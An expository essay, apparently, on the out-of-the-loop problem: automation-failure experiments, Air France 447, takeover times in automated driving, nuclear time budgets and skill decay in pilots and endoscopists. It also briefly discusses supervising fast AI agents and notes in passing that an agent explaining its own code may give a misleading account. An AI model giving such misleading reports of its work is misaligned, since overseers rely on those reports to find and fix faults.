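*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested what happens when people lose an automated helper. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules drawn from human expertise. The researchers compared full automation with intermediate arrangements in which the participant kept part of the decision. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

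After the failure, people who had relied on the system took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. People stayed more aware and recovered better with intermediate automation than with full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People choosing a route themselves have to weigh the alternatives, but they can watch a system choose one without doing so.

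Endsley and Kiris's participants had no second task to distract them, yet their decisions still slowed. In the 1993 flight simulation, people whose only job was monitoring detected failures very well. Removing competing duties may therefore help people notice a failure without giving them the understanding they need to deal with it. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Slower route choices by students in a laboratory are also weak evidence about real accidents.

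### The lumberjack hypothesis

The lumberjack effect that Endsley reports is a hypothesis that psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. While the software works, a more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate and reduce their workload. If it fails or gives wrong guidance, their performance should suffer more than with a less automated one.

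To test this, researchers need to define "more automated". They usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. Automation increases when a machine takes on a later stage, or when it does more of the work within a stage.

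In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties, and then calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means that a measure rose consistently with automation, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that there was no trend.

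| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, the experiments support the hypothesis, but their results vary. Situation awareness fell as automation increased in five experiments, showed no trend in four and rose in two. One of those two was Endsley's own follow-up with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In that experiment, more automation was associated with better routine performance, better situation awareness and a higher workload, but had almost no relation to how well people recovered from a failure.

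The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. There the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, which would fit Endsley and Kiris's explanation. But that figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure manual performance after a complete breakdown.

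Ranks also show only the direction of a trend, so a designer can't use them to tell whether recovery took 5 percent longer or five times as long. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

### The challenge from control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had studied automation with professional operators in the control-room simulator of the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. They subtitled their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment". Beyond objecting to the choice of participants, they argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they doubt that anyone can predict performance in a reactor control room from experiments on simple tasks.

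Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later tested the hypothesis with licensed nuclear crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's entire control room. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The expected effects on workload and on how crews handled failures did not appear.

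Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the simulated failure, a valve in the plant did not close, while the procedure system kept working. It would not be surprising if more support from a working system did no harm, or even helped crews deal with the valve. Testing the hypothesis would require the procedure system itself to disappear or suggest a wrong step.

Their second objection is to how Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. The crews judged which plant readings were important, which an experienced operator could partly do from general knowledge. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a real difference.

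Wickens and colleagues also think Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which showed more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation. Those ratings deserve some weight because experienced operators may see a danger that a few test scenarios don't reveal. But people are poor judges of their own situation awareness, so the ratings aren't conclusive.

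In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. In a later exchange, Skraaning and Jamieson questioned what researchers count as an automation failure. Most experiments simulate a sudden, unexplained loss of one function. In real accidents, the automation may receive false data from a sensor, or work exactly as designed in conditions its designers had not foreseen. They cite a review of 164 studies of automated driving, only two of which used these wider, systemic failures. They argue that lost or misleading support matters to the operator, whichever component caused it.

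Both sets of results could be correct. The meta-analysis is fair evidence that people doing simple tasks recover worse from losing a more capable helper, though most of the participants were students. The reactor study suggests that a working aid does not obviously weaken experts' response to a plant fault, though it was too small to rule out a moderate effect. It doesn't show what licensed crews would do if they lost the aid. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also reports good results from a complex control environment. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted phases, and performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. But a disruption in the work is different from a failure of the automation.

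### When more automation pays

Even if the lumberjack hypothesis is right, more automation can still be the better choice. Suppose that, compared with a person working unaided, an automated system gains 10 units of value in each routine case and loses 200 in each case where it fails. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. If the system fails in a share *f* of cases, its average benefit is

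10 × (1 − *f*) − 200 × *f*.

This is zero when *f* is 10/210, or about 4.8 percent. If the system fails in 2 percent of 1,000 cases, it gains 9,800 units and loses 4,000, so it is well worth having. If it fails in 10 percent, it gains 9,000 and loses 20,000.

Suppose a more automated version gains 12 units in each routine case but loses 400 in each failure, because its supervisor understands less when it stops. It beats unaided work if it fails in fewer than 12/412 of cases, about 2.9 percent. If both versions fail at the same rate, it beats the first only when that rate is below 2/202, just under 1 percent. Between those rates, it would look like a success compared with unaided work, although the less automated version would have done better.

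Wickens and Jamieson disagree, in effect, about whether the 200 grows to 400. If the loss per failure does not increase with automation, the second version is better at any failure rate because it gains more in routine cases. The meta-analysis can't provide the two numbers because it recorded only ranks. A designer would have to estimate them for the particular system, and the loss per failure is usually harder to estimate because failures are rare.

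If supervisors diagnosed failures well enough to halve the first system's average loss to 100, the system would be worth having at failure rates up to 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. But the average is a poor guide when a single failure could kill hundreds of people.

### Air France 447

On the night of May 31, 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. About eight minutes later, at 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected after the speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board. French accident investigators recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later and published their final report in 2012.

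The autopilot disconnected as its designers intended, so this was a systemic failure of the sort Skraaning and Jamieson describe. The crew received a visual and an audible warning, so the failure was not silent. The co-pilot who was flying immediately said that he had the controls. Within about ten seconds of the disconnection, both men had remarked on the loss of reliable speed readings.

But the flying pilot had also pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to go down. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The flying pilot kept pulling it up, and neither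 co-pilot mentioned the stall.

The false speeds do not fully explain this, because all three speed displays were correct about a minute after the disconnection. The investigators thought that the flying pilot may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. The noise of the air and the shaking of the aircraft could have given that impression, and the display had shown a warning about maximum speed but none about minimum speed.

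In Endsley's terms, the co-pilots had part of the first level of situation awareness, perception. They perceived the loss of speed information, and one of them perceived the climb. They did not foresee that the climb would use up their speed, and later they did not comprehend that they were stalling.

The aircraft gave the pilots little help. Its flight control computers had a check for several blocked probes, which was triggered, but the cockpit display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a change in the flight controls. It did not show that the measured speeds were unreliable. The stall warning was even less helpful, because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the computers began treating the readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings could become valid and the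 warning would start again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was close to the altitude it had been at when he left, but it was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. He had not seen the climb or the loss of speed that explained the fall. He would have had to ask the co-pilots what had happened, and they could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. He had been away for less than ten minutes, but he lacked the understanding of the situation that Bainbridge's operators came in early to build.

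The crew also had less useful time than the full four minutes. The investigators judged that by about 2:12, two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered.

Monitoring does not explain all of this. A crew flying by hand would also have lost its speed readings, and the investigators gave weight to surprise, the design of the displays and the pilots' lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The two pilots' confusion was not unusual. The investigators studied other flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that none of the crews had applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant.

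Those earlier crews could misunderstand the situation without crashing, because the aircraft would stay close to level flight as long as nobody made large control movements. On Air France 447, the misunderstanding became fatal because the pilot acted on it. The safety assessment had assumed that any crew would first steady the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the problem, but this crew's failure to steady the aircraft made the problem almost impossible to diagnose.

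### Taking over an AI agent's code

A programmer who has to repair code written by an AI agent starts with a similar disadvantage. The agent chose how to divide up the program, what data to store and which errors to handle, and the programmer may have approved the result without working through any of those choices. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers taking shortcuts by relying on the agent's plan and on unit tests, but these shortcuts do little to help the programmer understand the choices. The programmer can learn from a passed test that one part gave the expected output, but not why the agent built it that way or what else depends on it.

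Code, unlike an aircraft in flight, doesn't change while someone studies it. A programmer can reread it, run it with the same inputs and change one line at a time until the fault appears, so in many cases poor understanding will only add hours of work. The programmer's position is closer to a pilot's when the fault is in a service that people are using, because data may be disappearing while the programmer is still learning how the program stores it. The programmer can ask the agent to explain, but its account may be misleading.

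If Endsley and Kiris's result applies to programming, programmers who make the design decisions and leave the agent to write the code should find faults faster than those who accept a finished program. The meta-analysis also suggests this, since the largest losses appeared when the machine began choosing the action. Neither study tested programmers, whose work allows far more time for reading and checking than a navigation task does.

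The same uncertainty applies to other office work. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* for their implications for automated business processes. They propose that people who rely on such automation lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity and then struggle to respond when the technology fails. This is plausible, but much of the research they reviewed concerns vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants. They offer the idea as a starting point for research on offices and did not test it there.

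Their review also reports that people who feel no time pressure may take longer to resume control, and that people doing several tasks at once respond more slowly. The extra time in an office is therefore less reassuring. A clerk whose automated invoicing system has stopped may have all afternoon to work out why, but may not begin until customers complain.

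## The time a takeover needs and the time available

Whether a takeover succeeds depends on how the time required compares with the time available, also called the time budget. The time required is how long people need to notice the failure, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Suppose a control room operator takes 40 seconds to notice an alarm, three minutes to find the fault, 20 seconds to choose a remedy and a minute to carry it out. The operator needs five minutes in total, so the rescue fails if a tank overflows after four. The time available varies widely. A clerk with a whole afternoon to repair an invoicing system can start late, work slowly and still succeed, but the crew of Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

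Both times vary. One operator finds the fault faster than another, and the tank fills faster on some days than on others. Any wait in a queue for outside help adds to the time required. A designer therefore needs to know the probability that the time required will exceed the time available.

### How nuclear analysts make the comparison

Nuclear engineers often have to judge whether a plant's crew could complete an emergency task before a deadline. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a method for this, called IDHEAS-ECA, in 2022. An analyst writes a timeline of the accident and identifies the critical tasks, which are those the crew must complete for its response to succeed. Each task draws on up to five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. Coordination matters when, for example, the control room has to send someone to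 turn a valve by hand.

The analyst then estimates two probabilities. One, *P*c, is the chance that people make a mistake in one of these functions. The other, *P*t, is the chance that they run out of time. The overall probability of failure is

1 − (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*t).

If the crew has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake (*P*c) and a 5 percent chance of running out of time (*P*t), it fails about 5.95 percent of the time. Preventing every mistake would lower that only to 5 percent, while removing the risk of running out of time would lower it to 1 percent.

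To find *P*t, the analyst needs a range of values for both the time required and the time available. For an emergency in a confined space, NRC analysts drew the time required as a bell curve and the time available as a line at 60 seconds. The area under the curve beyond the line is the probability of being too late.

Estimating the time required and the time available is harder than applying the formula. According to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), analysts get the time required from walkthroughs, feasibility studies, recorded training times and interviews with experienced operators. They typically reduce these to one number, such as the average or the 95th percentile, which can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson,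 2024) describes a workshop at which four NRC specialists and two from industry discussed how to estimate both times. The method relies partly on expert judgement, even in an industry with detailed procedures and regular simulator training.

### Why the average misleads

Nobody can take over instantly, but there is no upper limit on takeover times, and a few people take very long. Most times therefore cluster at the short end, with a long tail of slower ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape.

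Consider an invented group of drivers with a median takeover time of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the natural logarithmic scale. About two thirds of them take between 1.6 and 5.5 seconds. The share who need longer than a budget of *b* seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(*b*/3) / 0.6),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Time budget | Drivers who need longer |
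|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 20% |
| 7 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 2% |
| 19 seconds | 0.1% |

The average takeover time in this group is 3.6 seconds, but if drivers had 5 seconds, one in five would still be late. Even with 10 seconds, the interval that UN Regulation 157 sets for takeover requests in automated lane keeping, about one in 45 would be late. For only one in a thousand to be late, drivers would need more than six times the median time.

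Failures can become more common even when the typical driver responds faster. Suppose a new warning sound makes most drivers quicker but confuses others, so that the median falls to 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation rises to 0.9. The share of drivers who miss a 10-second budget then rises from about 2 percent to about 6 percent.

Variation in the budget adds to the risk. With a fixed budget of 7 seconds, 8 percent of the original group are late. If the budget varies independently of the driver's speed, with a median of 7 seconds and a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.4, 12 percent are late.

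The curve also leaves out people who would not respond at all. If one driver in 50 is asleep and does not wake, about 4 percent of drivers miss the 10-second budget. About 2 percent would still miss a 19-second budget, because extra time doesn't help the drivers who stay asleep.

### Measured takeovers in cars

Driving researchers have measured takeover times in far more experiments than researchers in most other fields. Much of their work concerns conditional automation, which lets the driver do something else until the car signals them to take over. Partial automation, which is already common, requires the driver to watch the road throughout.

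Many of the experiments put drivers in emergencies, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how long people take when nothing is urgent. They put 26 drivers in a Jaguar fitted out as a simulator, travelling along a motorway at 70 mph in moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a computer-generated voice prompted the driver to take control or hand it back. The researchers told the drivers to comply only when they felt safe doing so.

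Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports that drivers who were only monitoring the car took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control, with a range of 2.0 to 25.8 seconds. Drivers who were reading a magazine took a median of 6.1 seconds, with a range of 3.2 to 21.0 seconds, so the slowest takeover was by a driver with no other task.

In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argued that designers should accommodate this whole range instead of the mean or median. Eriksson added that a lead time taken from emergency experiments, such as 7 seconds, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in an ordinary handover, needlessly endangering others. This is a good argument for giving early notice when the car's limits are known in advance, for example at a motorway exit. But we can't tell from the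 experiment how many drivers would fail in an emergency, because someone who took 25 seconds with no deadline might have managed in 5 if they had to.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average or median takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants to examine what makes people slower or faster. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The comparisons below come from experiments that tested both conditions, so differences between laboratories matter less.

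| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds | six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds | six or more |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 seconds | six or more |
| Receiving a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds | six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second | six or more |
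| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 seconds | four or five |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of sight alone | −1.41 seconds | four or five |

Holding a phone seems to slow a takeover mainly because drivers have to move their arms back to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this movement takes longer than perceiving the request and thinking about it. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where a takeover might be urgent. They found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, perhaps because older drivers choose to respond promptly even though their basic reactions are slower.

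People take longer to take over when they have more time, often because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. In one experiment, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds on average. Unhurried takeover times can therefore exceed the time drivers need, and an analyst who compared them with emergency deadlines would predict too many failures. Takeover times measured in emergencies, however, may be too short for a safe takeover. Zhang and colleagues note that some fast responses involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

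### From hands on the wheel to safe control

Some researchers measure takeover time until the driver's hands return to the wheel, others until the driver makes a deliberate input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) favour the deliberate input in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10 percent of its travel. The time a driver takes to get into position changes little from one situation to another, probably because the movement is mostly reflex, so designers can learn little from it about whether the driver understands what is happening on the road.

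Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compare, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the time budgets that the researchers suggested left another 6.00 seconds. Drivers need the buffer because their first deliberate input only begins the recovery. But 6 seconds is a rough figure that partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test, since in eight of the ten studies behind it they suggested the longest budget they had tested, or more. A much longer buffer isn't always better, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

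Driving researchers also tend to count the time budget up to the obstacle or the system's limit, which is later than the last moment when braking can stop the car in time. At 120 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 69 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at full speed. A driver who gets a request 7 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle must therefore start braking hard within 4.9 seconds to stop in time. In the invented group above, about 20 percent would start too late, compared with the 8 percent who need more than 7 seconds. Some of those who start too late might still steer around the obstacle.

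*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of partially automated cars. Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. The median time to resolve the conflict was about 2.1 seconds, and roughly a quarter of the conflicts lasted more than five seconds.

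Time to collision can keep falling even when the driver has taken over well. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and gaining at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. The driver brakes so that the difference in speed shrinks by 2 metres per second every second. Three seconds later the time to collision has dropped to 2.25 seconds, although the driver is braking steadily and the cars will end up 5 metres apart. Wang and Zhou show that danger commonly grows for a while after a person takes control, so a test that ends when the driver first touches the brake misses part of the takeover.

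### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. People who know they can't be hurt may respond less urgently. Liang and colleagues cite reports from four manufacturers covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars. The average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, mostly quicker than in simulators. But those drivers were probably testing the cars and watching for trouble, so their times are probably a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners would take over.

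Participants also know that a takeover is coming. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, participants practised for ten minutes with the simulator and the takeover process. In each trial, the car drove itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before asking them to take over, with a 7-second time budget. The random timing stopped them from predicting the exact moment of the request, but they almost certainly expected one. Practice helps make comparisons between conditions fair, but it removes the surprise of a first failure. In the meta-analysis, drivers were one second faster in their second takeover than in their first, which is a rough indication of how much that surprise matters.

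An owner's first emergency may come after hours of uneventful driving. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes measuring people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving. Their brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were driving the car themselves. She concludes that cars that rely on a driver to step in need ways to detect whether the driver could do so in time.

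A more serious gap in the evidence on degraded AI is that participants in most experiments are alerted to the failure. They received a takeover request in 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed. A car can issue a request only if it detects that it needs help, which the software in Tempe did far too late. In the conditions without a request, participants still responded to a critical event in front of them. The half-second advantage of a request is therefore weak evidence about cases in which a car drifts slowly out of its lane or fails to recognise something in the dark.

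Eriksson's thesis describes an experiment closer to a silent failure, in which the automation disengaged without a prior takeover request. The drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. Eriksson suggests that the lack of notice may have slowed them, because they had to work out why the car had changed modes. In a truly silent failure, people would not even have the disengagement to alert them.

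The averages also leave out people who never responded. If 90 of 100 drivers take over in 3 seconds and the other 10 hit the obstacle, the published average is 3 seconds. Most of these problems make the published times shorter than drivers would need after a silent failure on a real road, although the lack of danger in a simulator may have the opposite effect. The relative effects are more reliable than the times themselves, so an engineer has better grounds for banning handheld phones than for promising that 7 seconds is enough.

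### Matching the response to the speed of the failure

Bainbridge proposed a way to decide which failures to leave to a person. It depends on how fast the failure develops.

| Speed of the failure | Response | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Within a few seconds, without warning | Automatic | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, or no such process if failure would be unacceptable |
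| Slower, but too fast for diagnosis | Practised manual actions that "buy time" | Frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and enough knowledge to cover every category of failure |
| Several minutes or more | A person works out what is wrong | A process that can safely wait |

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If the process has to keep running and a failure requires more actions than a person can perform in time, the automation should perform some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator.

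Practised actions help because they let the operator make the system safe before finding the fault, which is the slowest part of the rescue. The operator in the opening example needed five minutes and had four. Suppose the operator had learned to close the inlet valve whenever the level rose too high, which takes 15 seconds. With 40 seconds to notice the alarm, the tank would be safe in under a minute, and the operator could then take as long as necessary to find the fault. But the practised action may not suit the situation, which is why Bainbridge insists on understanding the possible failures first. If the tank supplies cooling water, for example, closing the inlet could cause a worse problem than an overflow.

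Bainbridge gives no exact boundaries, and they will differ between tasks. Driving is hard to place because the time budgets that Liang and colleagues list, between 5 and 15 seconds, are too short for much diagnosis. Most drivers are well practised at braking, but braking may be the wrong response on a busy motorway.

Nuclear engineers apply the same principle through formal criteria. The industry standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) sets time requirements that designers must meet if the safety analysis is to count on an operator's action. These requirements help determine whether designers may leave a safety action to an operator or must automate it. Before assigning the task to a person, designers therefore have to ask whether that person would have time to do it, which is the step that Cummings thinks designers of AI systems miss.

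### Agents that act faster than people can read

An AI agent working on a computer can delete a folder or send an email in less than a second. Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds, and each action adds 40 words to its log. A supervisor who reads four words a second needs ten seconds per action. If the agent makes a mistake in its twentieth action, the supervisor finishes reading about it 160 seconds later. By then the agent has taken another 80 actions, some of which may depend on the mistake.

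*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines this kind of mismatch by drawing the person and the machine as separate loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different rates. In the paper's invented example, an AI recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller after an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. If the controller can't understand the recommendation quickly enough, the AI is no help. If this happens several times, the controller may start to ignore the AI or accept its recommendations without understanding them.

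Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. An agent that waits for approval before each important action meets the speed requirement. The user then has as much time as they want to check the action, but may use little of it because of approval fatigue.

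For an agent that doesn't wait, the time available depends largely on how long its actions can be undone. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, someone has up to 30 days to restore a file that the agent deleted, provided nobody needs it sooner. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover a minute later. Under Bainbridge's rule, a person can diagnose the deletion, but an automatic check has to stop the payment before it leaves.

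A stop button can give the user more time before taking over, since they need to know only that something is wrong to press it. It works best when stopping is harmless. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one while customers continue to place orders. The user then has to keep the service running while finding out what the agent has done, so they have less time for diagnosis than they might expect after stopping the agent.

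## How unused skills decline

Extra time helps only a person who knows how to do the work. Someone who has to take over may have lost the skill through disuse, or may never have learned it because the machine was already doing the work when they joined. An organisation can also lose the people who had the skill, even if everyone who remains is as capable as before.

To show that disuse has eroded a skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of disuse. To show that a newcomer has failed to learn the skill, they need to compare that person with a similar newcomer who learned without the machine. Trifonov and Levit (2026) draw this distinction in *The generative paradox*, a position paper on AI in education, and point out that unchanged performance is not evidence of decline. A student who solves equations no better after a term with an AI tutor has not lost any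 skill, but may have learned less than they would have without the tutor. An organisation needs to know how many people on a given shift could do the task by hand.

### Bainbridge's former manual operators

Bainbridge described how process plant operators lose control skills they don't use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. The skill of judging how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring for years may control the plant like a beginner. That operator also has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last correction.

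People also forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She argues that operators develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge reported some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills". Later generations of operators would not have those skills, because they would never have run the process by hand. If she was right, the early record of automation was misleading, because the people rescuing the plants had learned their trade without it. A manager who counted the successful rescues would have credited the automated system with skills that operators had gained under manual control.

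Bainbridge raised this only as a worry. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much operators value their skills, since those who keep them know they can take over.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are good subjects for studying disuse, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 volunteers who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a route that the pilots program in advance. The pilots flew a full 747 simulator with different parts of the automation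 switched off. A copilot working for the researchers did routine jobs on request but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying held up well. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying from the basic instruments alone, but only two said they still practised it. While flying the arrival by hand, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in about 10 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, a busy manoeuvre. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as rusty and report few serious errors.

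The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to find their way with radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do and none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and flew to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart and ended up at least two nautical miles off. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made no errors of this sort.

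The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces them.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | What happened | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

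Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. During the third fault, which resembles the one on Air France 447, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar failures.

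Because the researchers tested each pilot only once, they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost, but they describe an older experiment that did. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of a flight. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that well-learned control skills outlast the thinking that goes with them. Diagnosis, which often takes up most of a rescue, depends on that thinking.

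Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that whether pilots keep the skill depends on whether they follow along while the computer navigates. This is plausible, but with 16 pilots we can't rule out that some people are less careful both at following along and at navigating.

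### Polish doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence on AI and declining skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

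*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the AI was active on randomly chosen dates. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

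Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so other changes may have affected the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the records don't include inspection times. The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which would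 lower the detection rate, though more of them were men, which would raise it.

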